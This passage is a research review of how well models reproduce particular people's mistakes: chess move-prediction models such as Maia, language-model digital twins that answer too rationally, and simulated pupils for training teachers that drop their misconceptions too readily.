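If a model predicts a careless annotator's labels and a careful annotator's labels with 70% accuracy each, it may have reached the limit for the careless one while learning nothing about what makes the careful one different. A higher score for the careful annotator would show a consistent pattern in their labels, but a low score wouldn't rule one out, because a better model might still find it. Asking both people the same questions again would immediately show which one answers consistently.

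Disagreement among real annotators can involve both error and legitimate difference. Yung and colleagues examined four workers who favoured particular labels. Two favoured "comparison" or "contingency", and the model learned when they would choose those labels. The other two favoured "no relation", which the model often failed to predict. They seemed to use this label whenever a passage was too difficult, so predicting it requires knowing what each worker finds difficult.

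The researchers also examined 300 labels by hand, of which 65% matched neither of the other two workers' labels for the same item. They counted 11% of the 300 as errors because they could find no justification for them. Another 31% reflected real ambiguity, and the rest came from the difficulty of the passages or the design of the task. By this count, only about one in six of the unmatched labels was an error, though that depends on what the researchers considered reasonable.

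Filtering out unusual annotators can therefore do more harm than good. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested common methods for removing spammers, or people who label without honest effort. Most spammers' labels were statistically similar to those of good annotators, and the spammers that the methods could reliably identify tended to follow a fixed pattern. With most of the methods, removing more people reduced the variety of opinions without improving the detection of spammers.

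Legitimate disagreement is easier to tell from error when several annotators share it. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model that estimates separate true labels for different groups of annotators. In simulations where a minority group systematically disagreed with the majority, the model recovered most of both groups' labels, and its estimates of each annotator's competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values. It was less accurate for the minority, partly because some items had too few minority annotators to distinguish a real difference from spam. A careful annotator who disagrees alone has no group to provide that evidence, so a developer would need repeated labels or explanations from that person.

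## How closely current models copy a person's errors

A developer can copy a person by training a model on records of what the person did, or by giving a language model information about the person and asking it to answer as they would. Chess is a good test of the first method because websites record every move, and chess engines, which play far better than any human, can grade each one. Researchers have tested the second method mainly with surveys and with psychology experiments on faulty reasoning. So far, the chess models have learned some of individual players' particular mistakes, while the prompted language models tend to answer more sensibly than the people they are meant to copy.

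### Chess models of a skill level

A strong chess engine that has been weakened may lose as often as a beginner, but it makes different mistakes. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) tested weakened engines on games from Lichess. They sorted players into nine rating bands from 1100 to 1900, left out opening moves and moves made in a hurry, and counted how often a program chose the same move as the player. The engine Stockfish, limited to looking a short way ahead, matched 33–41% of the moves. Every limited version predicted strong players better than weak ones, and the strongest versions predicted best even for fairly weak players.

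Maia is a neural network trained to predict the move a human chess player would make, whether or not the move is good. Nine versions each learned from 12 million games at one rating level. They correctly predicted roughly 46–53% of moves, and each did best on players close to the level it had learned from. Letting Maia look ahead lowered its accuracy by 5–10 percentage points, presumably because looking ahead steers it away from bad moves that people at these levels play.

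The researchers defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. All the programs were worse at predicting bad moves than good ones, but Maia still predicted blunders better than Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself.

Blunders are hard to predict partly because this test checks only the move to which the model gives the highest probability. If players blunder in several different ways, each one may be less likely than some other move, so the model can miss every blunder even when its probabilities are exactly right.

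The researchers also trained separate networks to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder, but not which blunder. Half the test positions led to blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best network was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone, and 71.7% when it also had information such as the players' ratings and remaining time. For positions that many people had faced, another network predicted whether more than a tenth of those people had blundered, and it was right 76.9% of the time. The researchers suggest this task is easier because grouping people's decisions reduces the noise.

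### Models of individual players

Two players with the same rating can have quite different weaknesses. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) built personal models of 400 Lichess players who had each played at least 20,000 games. For each player, they took the version of Maia trained on games by players rated 1900 and trained it further on 80% of that player's games. On games held back from training, the personal models matched 4–5 percentage points more of the player's moves than the best skill-level model did.

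The improvement depended heavily on how many games the player had played:

| Games by the player | Moves matched by the nearest skill-level model | Moves matched by the personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With only 1,000 games, the extra training made predictions worse, and the researchers suspect that the model fitted chance features of those games. With more data, the personal models were still ahead after 15 moves by each side, when only 0.02% of positions had appeared in the training games, so the improvement did not come only from memorising openings.

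The researchers then used the models to identify players. They tested every personal model on 100 games by one of the 400 players and chose the model that predicted the most moves. This identified the right player 98.3% of the time, compared with 0.25% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 95% when they left out the first five moves by each side and to 55% when they left out the first fifteen, so openings account for much of what makes a player recognisable.

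Identification this reliable requires only a small advantage in accuracy, so it doesn't show that the models are nearly perfect copies. Suppose the right model correctly predicts 55% of a player's moves and every other model predicts 50%. Over 3,000 moves, the right model gets about 1,650 correct and the others about 1,500, while chance typically shifts each total by only about 27. The right model will almost always have the highest total, even though it gets nearly half the moves wrong.

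### Whether the personal models copy blunders

McIlroy-Young and colleagues checked whether the models had learned each player's mistakes by repeating the identification test using only blunders. Accuracy rose from 98.3% to 98.9%. They conclude that mistakes are the most revealing moves and that a personal model blunders like the player it copies.

The first conclusion is too strong, because a rise of 0.6 percentage points among 400 players amounts to two or three people. The second is more convincing, because the model identified players as well from their blunders, only about 35% of the moves, as from all their moves. A model that had learned only a player's good habits should have done badly on blunders alone. Some of this accuracy may come from the opening, though, where a player can repeat the same dubious move in hundreds of games.

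A player's personal model also tended to assign a higher probability to the player's actual moves than the skill-level model did, whether those moves were the best available, small errors or blunders. But the personal models shared the skill-level models' main weakness of predicting bad moves less accurately than good ones.

Some of the remaining gap must be random error, which no model could predict. To measure it, we would need to know how often players repeat their move when they face the same position again. This is difficult in chess because positions rarely recur after the opening.

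Early attempts to model grandmasters with this method did not produce similar gains. McIlroy-Young and colleagues think this is because the strongest players usually choose nearly optimal moves, which ordinary engines already predict well.

### The current chess models

Newer systems have overtaken both kinds of model. For skill levels, the most accurate is Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, tested on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games:

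| Model | Moves matched |
|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Maia-3 is a single network that takes as input both players' ratings, the current position and the seven positions before it. In this comparison, Maia and Maia-2 were given no earlier positions. Monroe and colleagues point out that earlier moves can reveal a player's plans and weaknesses, so Maia-3 may pick up a little about the individual without being given the player's identity. The 57.1% covers good and bad moves together, so it doesn't show how much of the progress is in predicting mistakes.

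For individuals, the main advance is in how little data a model needs. A typical person would need about 1,000 hours to play 5,000 games, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, present a method called Maia4All that needs only 20 games. It works in three steps:

1. Train Maia-2 further on a varied group of "prototype" players with long records, giving each of them a separate vector.
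2. For a new player, use another network to find the most similar prototype, and copy that prototype's vector.
3. Adjust the copied vector to fit the new player's 20 games, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%. The older method achieved the same gain of 1.8 points with 5,000 games, and a gain of 5.2 points with 40,000.

The method seems better suited to errors that similar players share than to rare, peculiar ones. If similar players share a weakness, the new player's model starts out with it. But if a player makes a peculiar mistake in one game out of 50, a sample of 20 games has about a two-in-three chance of containing no example of it (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Even if the mistake appears, the model can learn it only if some setting of the vector produces it.

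Recent work mostly builds on Maia-3. *Matilda* (2026) models an individual as a set of deviations from what Maia-3 predicts for players of similar strength. *Amadeus* (2026), also based on Maia-3, learns compact style vectors for individual players of both chess and the video game Rocket League.

*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticizes move matching, the usual measure, because it checks one predicted move per position and so ignores the variability of a person's play. This matters especially for errors, because a model that always plays the most likely move can match more moves than one that samples, yet blunder less often than the person, much as the pooled chess models in an earlier section did at low temperatures. Someone who wants a faithful opponent to practise against should also check how often the model blunders and in what kinds of position.

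### Language models prompted to be a person

Peng and colleagues ran the largest test of digital twins, with 19 studies and 164 outcomes that they registered before collecting the data. The topics included politics, privacy, creativity and luxury goods. The participants were 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions for the Twin-2K-500 dataset. The researchers put each person's earlier answers in a prompt for GPT-4.1, then gave the person and the twin the same new questions.

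They compared these twins with versions that had less information. The table shows each version's accuracy, where 1 is a perfect match, and its average correlation across people.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

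The 500 answers improved accuracy by only 0.014 over a prompt with no personal information, and the improvement over demographics was not statistically significant. The answers helped the twins rank people, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.20. The researchers compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

The twins' answers also varied too little, with a smaller standard deviation than the people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In one study, almost all the twins reported that their father's education had ended with high school. On average, a twin's answer was 0.175 of the scale away from the answer GPT-4.1 gave with no personal information, and 0.252 away from the answer of the person it was copying. The person's record changed the model's answers, but usually by too little. This is a serious problem for copying errors, because mistakes particular to one person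 are often unusual answers.

Changing the language model did not help much. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several versions of Gemini, including Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0 gave the best results overall, with a correlation of 0.232. They also trained a separate conventional machine learning model for each outcome, using the same records and other participants' answers to the new question. Even with 650 participants to learn from, the correlation stayed below 0.29. Part of the reason may be that the 500 answers in the records don't contain much information about how someone will answer questions on other topics.

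### Twins that know and reason too well

The twins did better than the people on questions that had correct answers. They were much more accurate about companies' fees and surcharges. They also gave more accurate answers about how platforms such as Netflix choose recommendations, and were more likely to answer that they changed their viewing habits to influence future recommendations. On questions about using numbers in business decisions, they chose the textbook answer much more often.

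Peng and colleagues call this pattern "hyper-rationality". It appeared even though they prompted the model to account for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases".

The twins also failed to reproduce the human participants' attraction effect, a well-known irrational pattern. Suppose a shopper is choosing between a cheap camera and a better, more expensive one. Adding a third camera that costs the same as the expensive one but is slightly worse tends to make the expensive one more popular, although nobody has a good reason to buy the third. The researchers also count the twins' failure to show the compromise effect, a tendency to choose the middle option, as a sign of excessive rationality. But the human participants didn't show that effect either, so the twins matched them in this respect.

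Twins sometimes appear to have human biases when the experiment is famous. A default effect is a tendency to stay with whatever option applies if one does nothing. Peng and colleagues tested it in two settings:

| Setting | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a green energy plan | Default effect | No effect |
| Agreeing to be an organ donor | No effect | Strong default effect |

The organ donation experiment is a classic of behavioural economics, published in *Science* in 2003, so GPT-4.1 had probably learned its result from the training data, a problem known as leakage. Something similar happened in a study of false news. Earlier research had found that people share less false news after a prompt to think about accuracy. The twins responded strongly to the prompt, as that research would predict, but the people they were copying showed no reliable effect.

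In both cases the twins reproduced a published finding about people in general that did not hold for the people they were imitating. So a twin's biased answer may not match the answer its owner would give. A developer who tests twins only on well-known biases could easily conclude that they share their owners' weaknesses, when they have only learned the general biases described in textbooks.

The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views. Peng and colleagues think these groups may be better represented in the training data. The twins' excessive rationality could have a similar effect on questions with correct answers, because a twin that rarely makes mistakes will better match people who rarely make them.

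Surprisingly, the correlations were higher on questions about thinking and reasoning than on other topics. This is compatible with the twins being too rational, because they can rank people correctly while missing most of the mistakes those people make.

### Sixteen biases and six language models

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* used six language models to build twins of the 2,058 people in the original Twin-2K-500 data, who had taken part in 16 classic experiments on biased judgement. The study checked whether each model's twins, as a group, showed the same effects as the people. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16 effects, and the other five models reproduced between 5 and 7.

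One experiment tested whether people maximise, meaning that they always guess the more likely outcome, when they predict a series of random events. If a light is red 75% of the time and blue 25% of the time, someone who always guesses red will be right 75% of the time. Many people instead guess red about three times in four, to match how often it appears, and are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Only 30% of the people in the experiment maximised, but all six models did when imitating them. The models were therefore wrong about roughly 70% of the people they copied, because they gave a better answer than the person had.

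Another experiment tested for anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a person's estimate. People first asked whether Africa has more or fewer countries than some arbitrary number tend to give an estimate close to that number. Twins built with three of the models mostly ignored the number and recalled the correct answer, 54. They did so 99.95% of the time with Qwen 2.5 Max, 99.32% with Gemma-4-31B-it and 92.95% with gpt-oss-120b. These three models did show anchoring on a second question, and the three DeepSeek models showed it on both.

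A third experiment asked about a vaccine that carries a small risk of its own but lowers overall risk. About 45% of people typically refuse it, because harm from an action seems worse to them than harm from doing nothing. With every model except DeepSeek V4-Flash, fewer than 10% of the twins refused, and with two of those models only 0.2% did.

Twins that lacked a human bias weren't always rational. In an experiment on sunk costs, money that people had already spent influenced their next decision, though a perfectly rational person would have ignored it. With five of the six models, the money influenced the twins' decisions in the opposite direction.

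All six models reproduced the common error on the Linda problem, which describes a woman who sounds like a political activist. Many people judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. All six also reproduced the false consensus effect, a tendency to overestimate how many others share one's views.

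These results concern groups, so even 16 out of 16 would not prove that the twins copied individuals' errors. If 60 out of 100 people fall for a trick question and a random 60 of their 100 twins do too, the twins as a group show exactly the right amount of bias, but only about 52 of them match the person they imitate (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52).

In the same study, most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than random answers would produce. The models whose twins showed the most human biases may therefore still predict a particular person's biases poorly.

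### Why the twins are too rational

One proposed cause is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers reward the model for helpful, coherent and correct answers, which may suppress the intuitive wrong answers that people give. Another proposed cause is that language models favour likely continuations of a text, so they tend to give the typical answer instead of an individual's unusual one.

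A third explanation is the wording of the question. In the Linda problem, the description makes "feminist" a natural next word, so a model that has learned which words go together tends to make the same mistake as a person. The wording doesn't have this effect when the question asks for the number of African countries, because the model can retrieve the answer. This would explain why some biases survive and others don't. It also suggests that twins will be worst at copying errors that come from ignorance, tiredness or haste, since the model can retrieve facts the person doesn't know and doesn't get tired or rushed.

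*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* connects this to a broader theory of human error, in which many biases are sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time, memory and attention. A language model does not work under those limits, so there is less reason to expect it to take the same shortcuts.

Researchers have not yet separated these causes. The study suggests comparing models before and after their training as assistants, and replacing real facts with invented ones that a model could not have memorised. If anchoring returned when models were asked about an imaginary continent, that would support the idea that knowledge prevents it. DeepSeek's V4-Flash reproduced 11 effects, while the older V3 and V3.1 reproduced only 7. This suggests that excessive rationality may not increase steadily as models improve, although one family of models is weak evidence.

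Telling a model to take a more limited point of view doesn't seem to work very well. In another part of the study, twins answered questions that people had answered during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers varied whether the prompt gave the date, the state of the pandemic and recent events. The models could usually report the date and events correctly when asked, but the information barely affected their predictions. DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 in all twelve prompt versions. A twin of someone answering in August 2020 may therefore still draw on what people learned later.

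Statistical correction could fix part of the problem. Researchers can use a small sample of human answers to estimate how far the twins' average answer to each question is from the people's average, then shift all the twins' answers to compensate. In the study, this removed most of the difference in averages on personality questions but had little effect on the correlations across people. A similar correction for reasoning questions might make twins err as often as people do, but would not by itself make each twin err on the same questions as the person it imitates.

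### Why the chess models do better

The chess models avoid several of these causes. Maia learned from human moves, including mistakes, and had no later training that rewarded good play. A personal chess model also learns from hundreds of thousands of the player's own chess moves, while a digital twin gets about 500 answers, mostly on other subjects.

This makes it hard to say how much of the difference comes from training rather than prompting. Training alone is not enough, since the extra training on 1,000 games made Maia worse at predicting the player. Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 data, and it did not outperform the prompted version overall. But they trained that model on the whole group's answers, so the result doesn't show whether training a separate model on each person would work better.

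The relevance of the data seems to matter at least as much as the amount. In the psychometric study, twins that received only the most closely related measures, demographics and the bias experiments predicted people's answers to a personality test nearly as well as twins that received everything. If the same is true of errors, a developer who wants to copy the mistakes someone makes on tax returns should collect that person's old tax returns rather than give them a long personality survey.

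### More favourable results and the dispute over measures

Two earlier studies reported much better results for digital twins. Park and colleagues built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, the twins matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when they retook the survey. Toubia and colleagues, who created Twin-2K-500, reported the 72% accuracy and 88% ratio mentioned at the beginning of this report.

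Peng and colleagues, who include several creators of Twin-2K-500, dispute what these figures show. They object that the interview data are not public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. The first Twin-2K-500 study did not compare its twins with versions given only demographic information, and its twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people. Both studies also relied largely on well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the models' training data.

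The other disagreement is about how to calculate correlation. Park and colleagues correlated answers across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues correlated them across people for each question. The first measure gives a twin credit for predicting which statements most people agree with. Peng and colleagues prefer the second because social scientists more often want to know who will vote for a candidate or buy a product.

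The psychometric study calculated correlations both within a person and across people for the same twins. On the bias experiments, the correlations within a person were medium to large, while most of those across people were small. The same twins can therefore look good or bad depending on the measure, which could explain much of the apparent conflict between the studies. Some of the conflict may still come from a real difference in the quality of the twins. Peng and colleagues tested twins built from survey answers, and an interview might reveal things about a person that a survey does not.

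None of these measures isolates the person's errors. Suppose someone answers 100 factual questions and gets 80 right. A twin that always gives the correct answer matches 80 of the person's answers but copies none of their mistakes. Another twin matches 70 of the 80 correct answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, for a score of 78. The second twin scores lower but has learned much more about what the person gets wrong. Researchers could distinguish the two by reporting the match rate separately for questions the person got wrong, as the chess studies do when they break down results by move quality.

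## Simulated students: when the mistakes are the point

Trainee teachers who practise on a simulated pupil need it to make mistakes. If it answers every question correctly, the trainees have no misunderstanding to diagnose and nothing to explain. Developers of tutoring software need mistakes too, because a program that gives useless explanations will still seem to teach well if its test pupils already know the answers. The excessive rationality of digital twins is a flaw in survey research, but it would make a simulated pupil useless.

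### What a simulated pupil has to get wrong

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, explain that trainee teachers need simulations because chances to teach real classes are scarce, those classes expose them to only a few kinds of pupil, and practising on real children raises privacy and liability problems. Software developers want simulated pupils because these can hold thousands of conversations. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a test of AI mathematics tutors, uses them for this reason but acknowledges doubts about their realism.

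The mistakes also have to be the kind that pupils make. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) cites research showing that pupils learn more from teachers who know the common misconceptions, even after accounting for how well those teachers know the subject. Nobody can practise diagnosing misconceptions on a simulator that errs at random, because its errors don't come from misconceptions.

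Yuan and colleagues use the term "competence paradox" for the difficulty of making a broadly capable model behave like someone who knows only part of a subject. A prompt to act like a beginner changes how the model's answers sound, but it doesn't remove abilities such as subtraction, so the model's reasoning still draws on methods the beginner hasn't learned.

Yuan and colleagues' solution starts with an epistemic boundary, a statement of what the learner can use at a given moment (such as concepts, strategies and resources) and which misconceptions or gaps shape the learner's errors. The simulator should apply a misconception wherever it is relevant, and its explanations should follow from the stated boundary. On other questions, it should perform at the learner's level, without expert shortcuts or random failures. They also want developers to label their simulators from E0, with no stated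 limits, to E4, where data from real learners determine both what the simulated learner knows and how that changes.

A simulator can be faithful at three levels:

- **Error rate.** It is wrong as often as the learner.
- **Errors.** It is wrong on the same questions and for the same reasons.
- **Response to teaching.** It gives up a mistake after an explanation that would convince the learner, and otherwise keeps it.

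### One subtraction mistake in a lesson

*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) describes a simulated third-grader, Raphael, who has never understood borrowing. In each column, he subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top. For 325 − 74, he works out 5 − 4 = 1 and 7 − 2 = 5, brings down the 3, and writes 351.

| Problem | Correct answer | Raphael's answer |
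|---|---|---|
| 325 − 74 | 251 | 351 |
| 325 − 30 | 295 | 315 |
| 120 − 70 | 50 | 150 |
| 365 − 24 | 341 | 341 |
| 18 − 9 | 9 | 9 |

Raphael gets 365 − 24 right because it needs no borrowing, and 18 − 9 because he knows small subtractions by heart. Suppose a worksheet contains two-digit problems in which the first number has the larger tens digit and the ones digits are random. About 45% of the problems need borrowing, so Raphael gets about 45% wrong. A simulator that got a random 45% of the problems wrong would match his error rate but make different errors, and a trainee who compared its right and wrong answers would learn nothing about why Raphael makes mistakes.

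Suppose a teacher asks how many apples would be left if she took 30 from 325. Raphael should write the problem down and answer 315, but in one example the simulator answered 295. When another teacher offered a hint, the simulator replied that it had gone wrong by always subtracting the smaller digit. Raphael doesn't know this, so he should have said he thought his work was right. A simulator can also make the student less capable than he should be. Asked to take 70 from 120, one said it didn't know, although Raphael's method gives 150.

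How a simulated student should respond to a lesson on borrowing depends on what the exercise is for. In his profile, Raphael follows a teacher's directions for the moment but returns to his own method on the next problem, because the trainees are practising how to draw out a pupil's thinking. A simulated student used to test explanations has to be able to learn. In an example from Do and colleagues, a pupil with the same misconception answers 63 to 182 − 125. This pupil should change the answer to 57 after an explanation of borrowing, but not after hearing only that 63 is wrong.

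### Prompted models on a children's reading test

Even the error rate is hard to get right by prompting. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared language models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6, who had given 71,789 answers to questions about short texts. When the pupils were split into two halves by class, one half answered 68.7% of the questions correctly and the other 66.1%. Six models, told to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who "may not always answer correctly", got between 95.6% and 98.5% right.

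More capable models were less realistic. GPT-4o-mini scored 95.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 97.4%. Random guessing scored only 37.8%, but the spread of its scores across simulated pupils was closer to the real pupils' spread than any prompted model's was.

Balog and Bakken's remedy limits what the model can remember. It comes in two versions. In the first, which imitates a child who reads the text once:

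1. The model reads the text and writes down at most four facts from it.
2. The program removes the text.
3. The model answers each question using only those facts.

The second version imitates a child who scans the text for the answer. The model is given the question before the text and may keep only two facts. The limits come from psychological research suggesting that adults can hold about four items in mind at once, so the researchers didn't have to adjust them to fit the pupils' scores.

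The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The last column is the correlation between how hard each question was for the simulated pupils and how hard it was for the real ones.

| Who answered | Gap from the pupils' accuracy (points) | Correlation in question difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The other half of the pupils | 2.6 | 0.895 |
| Random guessing | 30.9 | 0.409 |
| Model with a prompt only | 27.9 | 0.241 |
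| Model that scans and keeps two facts | 23.8 | 0.455 |
| Model that reads once and keeps four facts | 3.7 | 0.301 |

Reading once brought the error rate almost to the pupils' level, but the errors were still largely on the wrong questions. With all six models, this version was worse than random guessing at predicting which questions the pupils found hard. Guessing does surprisingly well, probably because a guess is right half the time on a true-or-false question but rarely on a question that asks for every correct option, the type the pupils also found hardest. Scanning matched the pupils' difficulties a little better than guessing with four of the six models, but left accuracy much too high.

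Balog and Bakken also changed correct answers at random until the average error rate matched the pupils', but the questions' difficulty barely correlated with their difficulty for the pupils. Keeping randomly chosen facts worked about as well as letting the model choose the important ones, so the limit on memory seems to matter more than which facts the model remembers.

This method aims to imitate a typical fifth-grader and compares groups, using no information about any one child's abilities. The model also keeps its adult vocabulary and its skill at ruling out wrong options. A memory limit would not produce Raphael's mistake, because he can see the whole problem but has learned the wrong method.

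### Whether a misconception survives feedback

Do and colleagues tested the response to teaching directly. They used two collections of mathematics questions with known misconceptions. One was Malrule, which comes from a library that, as *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) explains, writes documented misconceptions as executable procedures. The other was Eedi, a set of real multiple-choice questions whose wrong options correspond to particular misconceptions. Each of seven models played a student who had just given a wrong answer, and then received one of three messages from a teacher:

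- Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer.
- Misaligned feedback addressed a different but plausible misconception.
- Generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong.

Let *F*_T, *F*_M and *F*_G be the shares of cases in which the model changed to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. The Selective Flip Score is

*F*_T − ½(*F*_M + *F*_G).

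A student who changes only after the relevant explanation scores 1. One who changes after any message scores 0. These are some of the results on Malrule:

| Model | After targeted feedback | After misaligned feedback | After generic feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

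No model scored above 0.14 on either collection, even when the prompt encouraged it to consider whether the feedback was relevant. The models seem to treat any criticism as a cue to solve the problem again with their own knowledge. Models that were better at finding the answer after generic feedback tended to score lower.

The prompt contained the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, which made the task harder. This can't be the whole explanation, because the stronger models often described the right misconception when first asked to explain the wrong answer, then dropped it as soon as the feedback arrived. A more serious limitation is that the test includes no real pupils. Some children would probably find their mistake after hearing only that the answer was wrong, and others would keep it after a good explanation, so a realistic score may be well below 1. But real pupils would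 be unlikely to produce a score as low as 0.01 with more than nine in ten corrected by every kind of message.

Further training used about 13,000 example replies written by GPT-4o-mini, in which students corrected themselves after targeted feedback and otherwise defended their answer, repeated it or became confused. This raised Qwen3-4B's score by 0.555 on Malrule and 0.250 on Eedi, and Llama 3.1 8B's by 0.447 and 0.090. Reinforcement learning usually raised scores a little more. After targeted feedback, the model received 1 point for correcting itself and −1 for not doing so. After the other messages, it received −0.5 for correcting itself and 0.5 for not doing so. With equal numbers of each type of message, the average reward is exactly two-thirds of the Selective Flip Score, so increasing the reward also increases the score.

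These models learned a rule about how students with misconceptions ought to behave, using examples that another model invented. They may be useful for testing whether a tutor finds the right misconception, but their training data doesn't describe any particular student.

### What happened when teachers talked to simulated pupils

Xu and colleagues studied 130 conversations between human teachers and simulated pupils, including Raphael. Annotators had marked 488 violations of the pupils' profiles in 3,339 pupil replies, about one for every seven. That is a poor estimate of the rate for simulators in general, because the researchers selected only conversations with at least one violation.

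In the subtraction exercise, 66.9% of the violations showed knowledge or methods the pupil shouldn't have, and 12.4% showed awareness of an error or learning that the profile ruled out. The figures were 55.4% and 10.7% for a science exercise, but only 36.5% and 7.7% for a first-grade addition exercise, where excessive competence accounted for less than half of the violations.

The researchers then recreated situations in which GPT-5.3-chat had shown too much competence, to see whether it would do so again. The model violated Raphael's profile 61.7% of the time when it received only the teacher's last question, 88.3% when it also received the original conversation, and 70.0% when it generated its own side of the conversation from the start. In the science exercise, the three rates were 21.6%, 37.3% and 33.3%. A simulator that passes a test of single questions may therefore still fail in a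 lesson. Part of the difference may come from the original conversations, which could already contain replies that were too clever for the pupil.

More capable models generally violated the profiles less often, which seems to contradict the other two studies. This may be because these profiles spell out the misconception and what the pupil must not learn, and stronger models follow detailed instructions better. Balog and Bakken's prompt gave only an age, and Do and colleagues' gave only a wrong answer. The comparison is also unfair to GPT-5.3-chat, because the researchers selected situations in which that model had failed. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5.5 violated the profiles slightly more often in conversations with reasoning effort set to high than with reasoning turned off.

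### Training on real students' answers

A written profile can describe a known misconception, but most students' mistakes don't come with a description. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, instead learn them from records of what students did. They built 60 simulators, each of one real person: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students. The training has two stages:

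1. Train one model per subject on the records of many students, so that it learns common mistakes and how a correction changes an answer. The mathematics model used 23,400 records from 200 students.
2. Train a copy of that model further on one student's own records. These numbered 1,000 for each chess player, 153 for each mathematics student and 73 for each learner of English.

The first stage matters because one person has so few records. In a test with three chess players, replacing the pooled records with many repetitions of one player's own records lowered the share of moves predicted correctly from 51.3% to 46.0%.

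The researchers tested the simulators on later records from the same students. For English essays, the score measures how closely the simulator's rate and types of error match the student's. For the other subjects, the score is the share of answers or moves the simulator predicted exactly.

| Subject | GPT-5.4 with a prompt | StudentSim |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 23.2% | 51.5% |
| English essays | 0.514 | 0.562 |
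| Mathematics | 61.2% | 63.8% |

The chess result is the best evidence that the method captures individuals. Maia-2, whose only information about a player is their rating, predicted 45.4% of the moves. In one position where three players made three different moves, their simulators reproduced all three. The comparison with GPT-5.4 is less fair, because the simulators also received Maia-2's five most likely moves and GPT-5.4 did not.

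The mathematics result is much weaker than it looks. Each question offered the student's actual answer alongside other students' common answers, and the student's answer was correct 70.6% of the time. A model that solved every problem would therefore score 70.6%, beating StudentSim without reproducing any mistakes.

Yang and colleagues also measured how often a simulator reached the correct answer after a tutor's help. StudentSim did so 90.7% of the time in chess and 91.8% in mathematics, compared with 71.9% and 71.0% for GPT-5.4. But this measure compared the simulator's answers with the correct answer, not with what the student did after the same help. A simulator that immediately accepted every correction would therefore get a perfect score, even if the student it was copying resisted correction. By Do and colleagues' measure, a mathematics simulator that corrected itself whatever feedback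 it received would score 0.

Finally, the researchers used StudentSim to train a chess tutor, which earned rewards when its advice improved the simulated student's move. Chess players found no seriously misleading error in 90.5% of its explanations, compared with 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student and 75.7% for one without this training. The better student may not explain the difference, because the StudentSim reward also included checks for false statements about the board and for a questioning style of teaching, which the GPT-5.4 reward lacked. The experiment also didn't test the value of copying individuals, because the student was the pooled model from the first stage.

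### A second model that decides what the person would know

In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) think assistants are the wrong models to start from. They prefer base models, which have not had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Base models reproduce many typical false beliefs and faulty methods, though less often than real people do.

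In the tandem method, a base model writes several possible replies and an assistant model picks one without rewriting it. In experiments, this preserved much of the variety of human conversation, but the experiments did not test whether the simulated people made realistic mistakes.

Kang and colleagues are exploring an extension that would address mistakes directly. The base model writes a reply, and the second model estimates the probability that someone with the person's background would know the fact or method it uses. The program accepts the reply with that probability. Otherwise, it has the base model try again without that fact or method. For example, if 30% of third-graders can borrow when subtracting, about 30% of the simulated third-graders could borrow, and the rest would have to answer some other way. Kang and colleagues have not yet reported results for this use.

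Even if the estimates were accurate, they would describe people with a certain background, so the method would produce a plausible type of learner. The program would also need to save its decisions, because if it drew a new random number for every question, Raphael might borrow correctly on one problem and not know how to on the next. To copy a real pupil, the second model would need evidence of what that pupil knows, such as their past answers.

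## When correctness should come before fidelity
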